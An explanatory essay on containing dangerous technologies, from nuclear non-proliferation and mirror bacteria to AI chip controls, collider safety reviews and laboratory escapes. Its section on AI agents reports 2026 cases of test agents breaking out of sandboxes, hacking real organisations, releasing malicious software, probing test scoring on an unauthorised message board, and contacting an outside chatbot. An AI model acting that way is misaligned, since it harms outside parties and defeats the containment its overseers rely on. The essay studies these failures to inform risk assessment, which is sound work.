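The order of the steps was an obstacle. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet counter-proposal required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether other countries were arming. A better sequence probably would not have saved the plan, because Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb.

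### Twenty nuclear powers, or nine

Four countries had nuclear weapons in March 1963, when President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. He called this the "greatest possible danger and hazard" (National Security Archive, 2025). Six more countries have built the weapons since then: China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa later gave them up, which leaves nine.

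Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, and received access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these members have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Nearly every country joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

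The early inspections had a large gap, because inspectors normally visited only the sites governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a research centre they had regularly visited. A 1997 agreement gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

The treaty's share of the credit is hard to determine. A government that does not want a bomb loses little by promising not to build one. Kennedy was also giving a warning rather than a forecast. Inspections made weapons programmes harder to hide, but alliances also gave many countries less reason to start one. West Germany and Japan, for example, could have built nuclear weapons but relied on American protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in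 1981 and Syria in 2007. In June 2025 it began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later.

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had made six when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993, and inspectors then checked its records and facilities. By that time Cuban troops had left Angola, where South African forces had fought them, the Cold War was over, and the white government expected to hand over power. The case shows that disarmament is possible once a government no longer wants its weapons, but it offers little guidance on how to persuade a government that still wants them.

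The worst leak of nuclear technology since the Manhattan Project came from Pakistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a firm connected with uranium enrichment, and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. He helped Pakistan enrich uranium, then sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of businessmen in several countries. In October 2003, Western governments seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, which renounced its nuclear weapons programme two months later. By then Libya had bought much of what it needed but had managed to use little of it. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

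North Korea got the bomb more through a failure of enforcement than of detection. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and soon after inspections began in 1992, measurements showed that it had produced more plutonium than it declared. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had 14 years' warning, but negotiations and sanctions did not stop the programme, and nobody was willing to risk a war that could devastate Seoul.

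The world has so far survived these failures because a new nuclear power has cities to lose and so can be deterred. A cheap weapon that could kill nearly everyone would need much stricter control. If six new owners appeared over six decades, as happened with nuclear weapons, one of them might be a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

### A bomb design from the library

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether a country with modest resources could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. It gave the task to two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only published literature, and they communicated with their supervisors in writing so that nobody's facial expression could give away a secret.

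The project, called the Nth Country Experiment, took three years. Nobody built the weapon, but a weapons specialist told Dobson and Selden that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. According to the National Security Archive, the laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could produce a credible design.

The physicists had advantages that a poor country might lack, including the laboratory's computers. Their supervisor, James Frank, did not think that just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory had chosen people from the top quarter of American physics doctorates. He also distinguished blueprints from the understanding and practical skill needed to use them. The Nuclear Museum notes that two experts wrote a critique of the design, but heavy censorship makes it hard to tell how serious their objections were.

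Even so, the laboratory estimated that the major expense would be making the plutonium, not designing the weapon. The plants would cost about $60 million, roughly $600 million at today's prices, and another $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. A reactor, its fuel supply and its staff are also much harder for a government to hide than a design. The National Security Archive judges that access to this material is still the most significant barrier to nuclear proliferation.

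Selden later said that a terrorist group that had obtained the material could make a bomb if it had enough technical skill and resources. Guarding existing stocks therefore matters even in countries that nobody suspects of wanting a bomb.

### A treaty without inspectors

Biological weapons have no equivalent of plutonium. A government can grow germs in the kinds of equipment drug companies use to make vaccines, and can destroy a culture long before an inspector arrives. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, making and stockpiling these weapons but provides for no routine inspections.

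The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. It created Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. At its height, the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

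Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheating but might expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own biodefence work. The first objection is serious, because finding a laboratory clean reveals little about what was there the week before. Inspectors could still have asked why a supposedly civilian institute needed so much capacity and so many guards.

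Few governments seem to have biological arsenals today, though the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes. Most governments probably avoid these weapons less because of the Biological Weapons Convention than because they have little use for weapons so slow and hard to aim. Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred attacks. Someone who wants to kill indiscriminately has less reason to avoid biological weapons.

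### The scientists who abandoned mirror life

Biologists now have a chance to keep one dangerous technology, mirror bacteria, from existing at all. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution could not produce one, because it works by small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once. Scientists might be able to make one in a laboratory.

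*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how the scientists involved changed their minds. Chemists made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, and others briefly warned that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life, but the idea seemed too remote to worry about. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria. They hoped to learn how to build cells and to produce long-lasting drugs. John Glass, a synthetic-cell pioneer who attended, recalls that everybody thought it was cool and that nobody in the room was an immunologist or infectious disease specialist.

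The biologist Kevin Esvelt began looking into the danger that year. In February 2022 he explained his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman could not, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. In late 2023 a larger group set out to refute the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. One member was Kate Adamala, who had shared the foundation's first grant for mirror-life research. She became convinced the risk was real, and was embarrassed not to have seen it herself. Glass said he began to feel ill as he realised where two decades of his work might lead.

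In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) explains that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and the immune system clears them. It might fail to detect mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not attack mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them.

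Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria could find enough to eat, even though most of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Some common bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no handedness, and they argue that these are plentiful enough in many places, including inside animals. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Medicines might protect some people and crops, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

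They therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, because someone else could remove the safeguards or repeat the work without them. They wanted funders to refuse such projects and governments to restrict the production of complete mirror genomes. They asked for no new limits on smaller mirror molecules, which are useful in medicine. In Think Global Health, two of the signatories estimated that a mirror bacterium was 10 to 30 years away.

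Critics doubt the danger of mirror life and how soon it could be made. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) that short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness and should still work. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that the danger is "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science.

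Perrin's evidence concerns fragments, and Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which whole mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Neither result shows how a body would respond to a living mirror bacterium, and nobody can find out directly without making one. Scientists can safely test how immune cells react to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work, and some are doing so. An independent review by Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety supported the warning's key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The case for restraint holds even if the danger is uncertain, because drug makers can produce useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

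Scientists disagree more about how early to stop. Many see the mirror ribosome as the critical step, since ribosomes are where cells make proteins. Adamala thinks the rest would be fairly straightforward once someone had made one. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce medicines more efficiently, and thinks there is a large gap between them and a living organism. In a survey of professionals reported in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), 27 per cent supported banning research explicitly aimed at mirror organisms, 31 per cent opposed a ban and 42 per cent were unsure. But 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering how to govern the field.

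Institutions have responded faster than they usually do to a hypothetical danger. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have said they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe.

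The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. A researcher who fails to report prohibited work could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy bans purely computational research only if it involves a foreign entity of concern. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require further legislation.

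No binding worldwide ban on creating mirror life exists, as two hosts of a September conference on the subject note in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026). They also report that University of Minnesota researchers assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals earlier this year, and that it copied its genome and divided for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, but similar methods could one day help someone build one. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues advise in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) that work on laws and treaties start now because they take so long.

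Few dangerous technologies could be easier to hold back than mirror bacteria. They do not exist, they promise little profit, and no government is known to want them. Scientists gave up a project they cherished, which shows that researchers do not always follow their curiosity. Yet two years of warnings from leading experts have produced only funding rules and recommendations, and in many countries a privately funded company could still legally try to make the bacteria.

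### Can chips be the new uranium?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, argues that advanced chips can play the role in AI that uranium played in nuclear weapons. It calls on governments to track these chips, stop smugglers and protect the most capable models from theft. The comparison depends on four conditions that helped or hindered control of the older technologies.

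| Technology | Scarce inputs | Visibility | Ease of copying | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or enriched uranium | High: large plants and radioactive traces | Low: every bomb needs more material | None for bombs, some for reactors |
| Biological weapons | Skill more than materials | Low: ordinary laboratories are enough | High: germs multiply | None for weapons, high for the same equipment |
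| Mirror bacteria | Mirror molecules and rare expertise | Moderate, if suppliers report purchases | High, once one exists | Low |
| Advanced AI | Leading chips and electricity | High for data centres, low for their use | High: a model is a set of files | Very high |

AI does well on the first test. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. No comparable group of companies ever controlled the world's uranium.

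The United States has used this advantage since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version just within the limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The United States restricted the H800 too in 2023, but the think tank Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. In December 2025, Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

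That decision shows how commercial value weakens control. A country loses very little trade by refusing to export weapons-grade uranium, but an export ban costs chip makers billions of dollars. The controls also have a narrower purpose than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They are meant to slow a rival, and they do not stop American companies from selling access to their models around the world.

The largest difference is that AI models are easier to copy. The Khan network could sell designs, but each buyer still had to enrich its own uranium. A finished AI model contains everything a thief needs except the computers to run it. A model with a trillion numerical settings, at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and a fast office connection could transmit it in under three hours. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had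 posted it online.

Developers also release some models for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated in May 2026 that the best openly available models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. By comparison, the United States kept its nuclear monopoly for 49 months, despite spies at Los Alamos. If a company keeps a dangerous capability to itself, an open model might therefore match it a few months later. The four-month gap is an average over general ability, so it could be longer for a particular dangerous skill, and it would grow if the developers of open models stopped releasing them.

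Hardware still matters after a leak, because a few chips can run only a few copies while a large data centre can run millions. The first superintelligence might need so much computing power that only a handful of companies and governments could use it. But the amount needed for a given result keeps falling. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that, because of better methods, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 64,000 chips to train would take 1,000, even if chips did not improve. The minimum material for a nuclear bomb depends mostly on physics and has not fallen at anything like this rate.

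### Impossible and necessary

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later joined Microsoft, expects such barriers to fail. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he argues that useful technologies almost always become cheaper and spread. Governments want an advantage over rivals, companies want profits and scientists want recognition, so a ban in one place only moves the work elsewhere. He treats nuclear weapons as a rare and partial exception because of their cost, complexity and the horror they inspire.

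Suleyman uses "containment" broadly, to include the power to restrict or shut down a technology at any stage. He thinks that uncontrolled spread could lead to catastrophe and that the surveillance needed to prevent it could lead to tyranny. He therefore concludes that containment looks impossible but must be possible. Needing containment is not evidence that it can be achieved, so "must be possible" is better read as a call for effort than as a prediction.

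In practice, Suleyman and the supporters of hardware controls disagree less than this suggests. Suleyman also recommends using the few companies that make advanced chips as choke points to buy time. Hendrycks and colleagues want better protection of model files and safeguards against malicious users as well as chip controls. They disagree about how long control could last, and the evidence on copying and falling costs favours Suleyman. Chip controls might keep the most powerful systems in few hands for some years, but there is little reason to expect these systems to spread as slowly as nuclear weapons did in the six decades after Kennedy's warning.

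*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, RAND, 2026) reaches a similar view: export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. In the long run, Sytsma would put less effort into controlling models and more into controlling the other things people need to do harm with them. For biological weapons, that could mean regulating the suppliers of synthetic DNA, which is easier than controlling a file that anyone can copy. This approach would not help against a model that caused harm directly through the computers it ran on.

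## Can containment ever be certain enough?

Controls on chips or DNA can keep a dangerous technology in few hands, but those who have it must still keep it under control. If a failure could kill everyone, they would have to be almost certain they could control it before they began. In 1942 a small group of American physicists had to decide whether they were certain enough.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

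At a meeting in Berkeley that summer, the physicist Edward Teller warned that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might heat more air and carry the reaction around the world. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. J. Robert Oppenheimer still thought the matter serious enough to take a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago.

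The fire could spread only if burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as X-rays, most of which escape because air is transparent to them. Bethe's estimates indicated that a bomb would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists were relying on theory when the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, watched the test and at first thought the atmosphere had caught fire, because the flash lasted longer than he expected.

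Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote a full report on the question in 1946, a year after the test. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as easily as their size would allow. Even so, they calculated that the energy losses always exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, to a factor of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees, but a bomb heats the air to only a few million. They still asked for more research because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

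That support came later, in the early 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee used a new accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. They found that the nuclei fuse less readily than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than 2,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, and it did not ignite the air.

The best-known estimate of this risk is doubtful. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's reply to a professor who repeated the figure in 1975: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might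 Blow Up the World* questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, because many of his quotations in it match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. The 1946 report gives a safety factor but no probability.

Bethe was right about the physics, but in July 1945 the argument for "impossible" was untested, and the people who relied on it also had to consider whether it might be wrong.

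### The bomb that was too big

Nine years after that first test, the Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons, when scientists from the same laboratory had expected 8 at most. According to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024), the explosion vaporised some 10 million tons of coral, sand and water and produced a cloud of fallout 100 miles wide. The United States evacuated more than 230 people from three atolls, one of which, Rongelap, became uninhabitable.

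*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) rejects the usual explanation, that the designers overlooked lithium-7, one of the fuel's two lithium isotopes. Modern computer simulations at Los Alamos, where Bates and Chadwick work, show that reactions in lithium-7 added little to the yield. A colleague at the rival laboratory in Livermore got similar results using that laboratory's own programs.

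Bates and Chadwick suspect that the real error lay somewhere other than lithium-7, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure. The lithium story is easy to believe because physicists did underestimate lithium-7. Between March and July 1954, they raised their estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fuel for fusion, more than sixfold. The surviving records are thin and outsiders can't run the weapons programs to check, so the cause may never be fully understood. If Bates and Chadwick are right, the designers missed something important in 1954, and experts then misidentified it for 70 years.

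Physicists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but they underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such calculations fail, but Bravo shows that they can fail even when the physicists are skilled, the stakes are high and the theory is well understood.

### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

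Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. A scientific report can give the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full chance is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is one chance in 1,000 that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, one chance in 1,000 that disaster follows. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure. That added risk would be the same if the report had claimed that disaster was impossible.

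Ord and colleagues think the chance of a flaw is higher than one in 1,000. By one estimate, journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if readers examined them all as closely as those in the top journals, and many other papers have flaws that don't warrant retraction. Between 1 and 2 per cent of drug doses in hospitals are wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the calculation. Physics papers may well be more reliable than either.

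An argument can be flawed in its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric. Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo as their example of a failed model and give the lithium explanation. The model did fail, so the example still works, but the lithium explanation now appears to be flawed.

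They anticipated such mistakes. They point out that even if their whole approach had a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million, because a tenth of one in a million is much more than one in a billion.

The weakest part of the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which has a large effect on the answer but which nobody has a good way to estimate. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the example would be two in a billion. A mistake in a safety report doesn't make an experiment dangerous, and most experiments with surprising results harm nobody. The formula is more useful for showing that a tiny reported risk is unreliable than for producing a better estimate.

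Some critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel out. Teller, however, had described a physical process by which a bomb might ignite the air, so his warning deserved investigation.

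### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders have had the most careful safety reviews of this kind. They smash atomic nuclei or smaller particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might produce a black hole or the planet-destroying strangelets that Bostrom describes.

The reviewers' main reassurance was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space, have been hitting the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon and stars have survived. One study used this argument to put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, near New York, below two in a billion per year.

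Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that study. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, over a million times the risk it reported. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the study had not allowed for the anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because nobody would be left to observe a destroyed Earth. They corrected for this and got an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. Thomas's argument suggests that the omission was less serious than Tegmark and Bostrom thought, but the reviewers had not considered the bias.

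The European laboratory CERN faced similar fears about its Large Hadron Collider. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered them with three arguments, each of which still works if the ones before it fail:

- Several physical theories predict that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If it did not evaporate, it probably could not lose its electric charge either. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived.
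- If black holes were both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or grow fast enough to have destroyed very dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each argument had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. The arguments are not fully independent, because the same physicists wrote them using some of the same basic theory. But the last argument relies on observations of stars, which would hold even if the theory of evaporation were wrong.

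Ord and colleagues praised this method but did not think it settled whether the collider was safe enough. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no good argument for a figure that low.

Mangano later spoke of a probability below 10^−40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that this number isn't robust, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is far larger than the estimate itself. The collider has run for years without harm, but a few safe years would be likely even if the yearly risk were one in 1,000. The much longer record of cosmic rays is a better reason for confidence. Superintelligence has no comparable natural record, because no system like it has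 existed anywhere people can observe.

### Escapes from laboratories

A collider is safe if the physics is right, but the safety of a laboratory that stores a deadly virus also depends on its staff, equipment and building. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox. Nobody had caught the disease naturally since October 1977. Parker did not work with the virus, but there was a smallpox laboratory on the floor below hers. Its staff assumed that their precautions kept the virus inside, and learned that it had escaped when doctors diagnosed Parker about two weeks after she fell ill.

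She died that September, and nobody is known to have died of smallpox since. Her mother caught it and survived. Health workers ended the outbreak by isolating and vaccinating people who might have been exposed. Investigators disagreed about how the virus reached her, and nobody has settled the question.

In 2004 researchers at a virology institute in Beijing were working with SARS virus that they believed they had killed. The virus infected nine people, one of whom died, and officials recognised the outbreak only after a nurse who had treated one of the researchers became ill. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus from a high-security site at Pirbright, in southern England, infected cattle on nearby farms. In both cases, the first warning came from a sick person or animal rather than the laboratory's own checks.

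These failures were rare, but many laboratories do such work. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of an escape in a year, a single laboratory will probably run for centuries without one, but among 100 laboratories the chance of at least one escape within ten years is 63 per cent. The world can recover from some of these failures because it has other defences. Smallpox had a vaccine, and hospitals could isolate SARS patients. If nobody could recover from an escape, laboratories would have to be far more reliable than they have been.

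### AI agents outside their tests

Several AI systems broke out of tests in 2026. In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and it assumed about 1,200 of them were isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of these agents broke into the real computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

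METR reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers or do damage.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One model released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, an agent in one of its training runs contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused much of its other work on its most capable models.

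The controls that failed were supposed to hold systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and an optimist can say that testing is meant to find such faults and that engineers can correct a misconfigured test. But Hugging Face, like the Birmingham doctors, announced the failure before the people in charge of containment had traced it to themselves.

An AI agent is also harder to contain than a virus. A virus does not look for a way out, so a long record without escapes is fair evidence that a room is secure. An agent may search for weaknesses while it works on its task, and a more capable agent will find more of them.

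Testing alone could not establish a very low risk, even if escapes were random. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of escape is below one in a million per run, a developer would need about 3 million runs without an escape. The result would apply only to that model, and only if it behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere. Perrow's theory of normal accidents gives another reason for doubt, because hundreds of agents that can message one another are complex and very fast.

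### What a theorem says about containment

If testing can't provide enough certainty, a developer might hope to prove mathematically that a system is safe. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that this is impossible in principle. The argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. This question is called the halting problem.

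No checker can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Suppose one could. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could write a second program that first runs *T* on *I*, shut off from the world, and then does something harmful. The second program would do harm only if *T* stops, so we could use the checker to learn whether *T* stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

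The theorem is about a checker that classifies every program correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a strategy that stops a program when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. The theorem does not rule out a more cautious checker that blocks every program it fails to prove safe, though this checker would also stop some harmless programs. A checker that blocked everything would be safe but useless, so the practical value of a cautious checker depends on how many useful programs it could approve.

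The theorem also doesn't prevent people from settling particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general procedure can identify them. When their paper appeared, nobody knew whether about 40 programs with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online group of researchers and amateurs settled every remaining case of that size, proving that the 1989 record of 47,176,870 steps before stopping could not be beaten.

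Engineers have also proved that some compilers and operating-system cores meet exact specifications. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that such proofs work for restricted kinds of program, but think a superintelligence could not be restricted like this because it would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the whole world as its input. Many programs in general-purpose languages, such as one that prints a single word and stops, are easy to prove safe, though.

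Their other, more serious point is that to prove a superintelligence would never harm anyone, a developer would need an exact definition of harm and an accurate model of the world, including the people in it. Nobody has either, and a proof that used a poor definition could be free of mathematical errors and still be wrong about the world, the kind of flaw that Ord and colleagues describe. Proofs are more promising for narrow claims, such as that a certain program cannot write to a certain part of a computer's memory.

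### How safe is safe enough?

Since the risk can't be reduced to zero, someone has to decide what level is acceptable. A one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8.2 billion people alive today equals 8,200 expected deaths, before counting future generations. Compton's supposed limit of three in a million would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths in 1945, when the population was smaller.

For ordinary dangers, Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable for an individual. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone exposes each person to the same risk. But when a million people each run a separate risk of that size, one of them can be expected to die and the rest survive, whereas the experiment would kill either everyone or no one.

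The Executive is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk from a single industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people exceeds one in 5,000 a year. For an accident that kills 50, that limit equals 0.01 expected deaths a year. The same limit on expected deaths would require the chance of an accident that killed 8.2 billion people to be no more than about one in 820 billion a year. The Executive never meant its rule for human extinction, but the calculation shows how demanding an ordinary safety standard becomes at that scale. No single argument can demonstrate a risk that low if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is wrong and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, because those chances multiply to one in a billion.

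*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) proposes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be for a warning to deserve attention. It compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after NASA launched it despite engineers' warnings about its seals. One objection to the comparison is that the engineers had evidence, while probabilities for AI are guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the difference is one of degree, since the engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and risk managers often have to use rough expert judgements.

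Another objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that anyone could then demand action by inventing a big enough disaster, however unlikely. The answer for AI is that the claimed probabilities are not tiny. In the survey that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, many AI researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more. They could be badly wrong, but a 10 per cent estimate would have to be 100,000 times too high for the true risk to be one in a million.

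### Growth in exchange for risk

A limit on expected deaths leaves out a technology's benefits. The Stanford economist Charles Jones includes them in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where he asks how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest example, AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. People can stop using it at any time and keep the income they have reached.

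Jones values a year of life at about six times a person's annual consumption. At that value, people gain 10 per cent of a year's consumption from another year of AI and lose 6 per cent (1 per cent of six years' consumption), so they continue. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

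How soon they reach that point depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

| γ | Years of using AI | Income at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With γ at 1, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but with γ at 2, they stop after less than five years. Even in the most cautious row, people accept a 2% risk, which is 20,000 times Ord's one in a million, because Jones asks how much risk the benefits justify rather than what risk is small.

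People would accept a higher risk of extinction for longer lives than for higher incomes. Suppose people have a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, value each future year 1 per cent less than the one before, and could use AI to halve their death rate. Their remaining life would be worth a third more to them, so they would accept up to a 25 per cent chance of immediate extinction to get it. Jones likewise finds that people who would take little risk for money might take a large risk for much longer lives.

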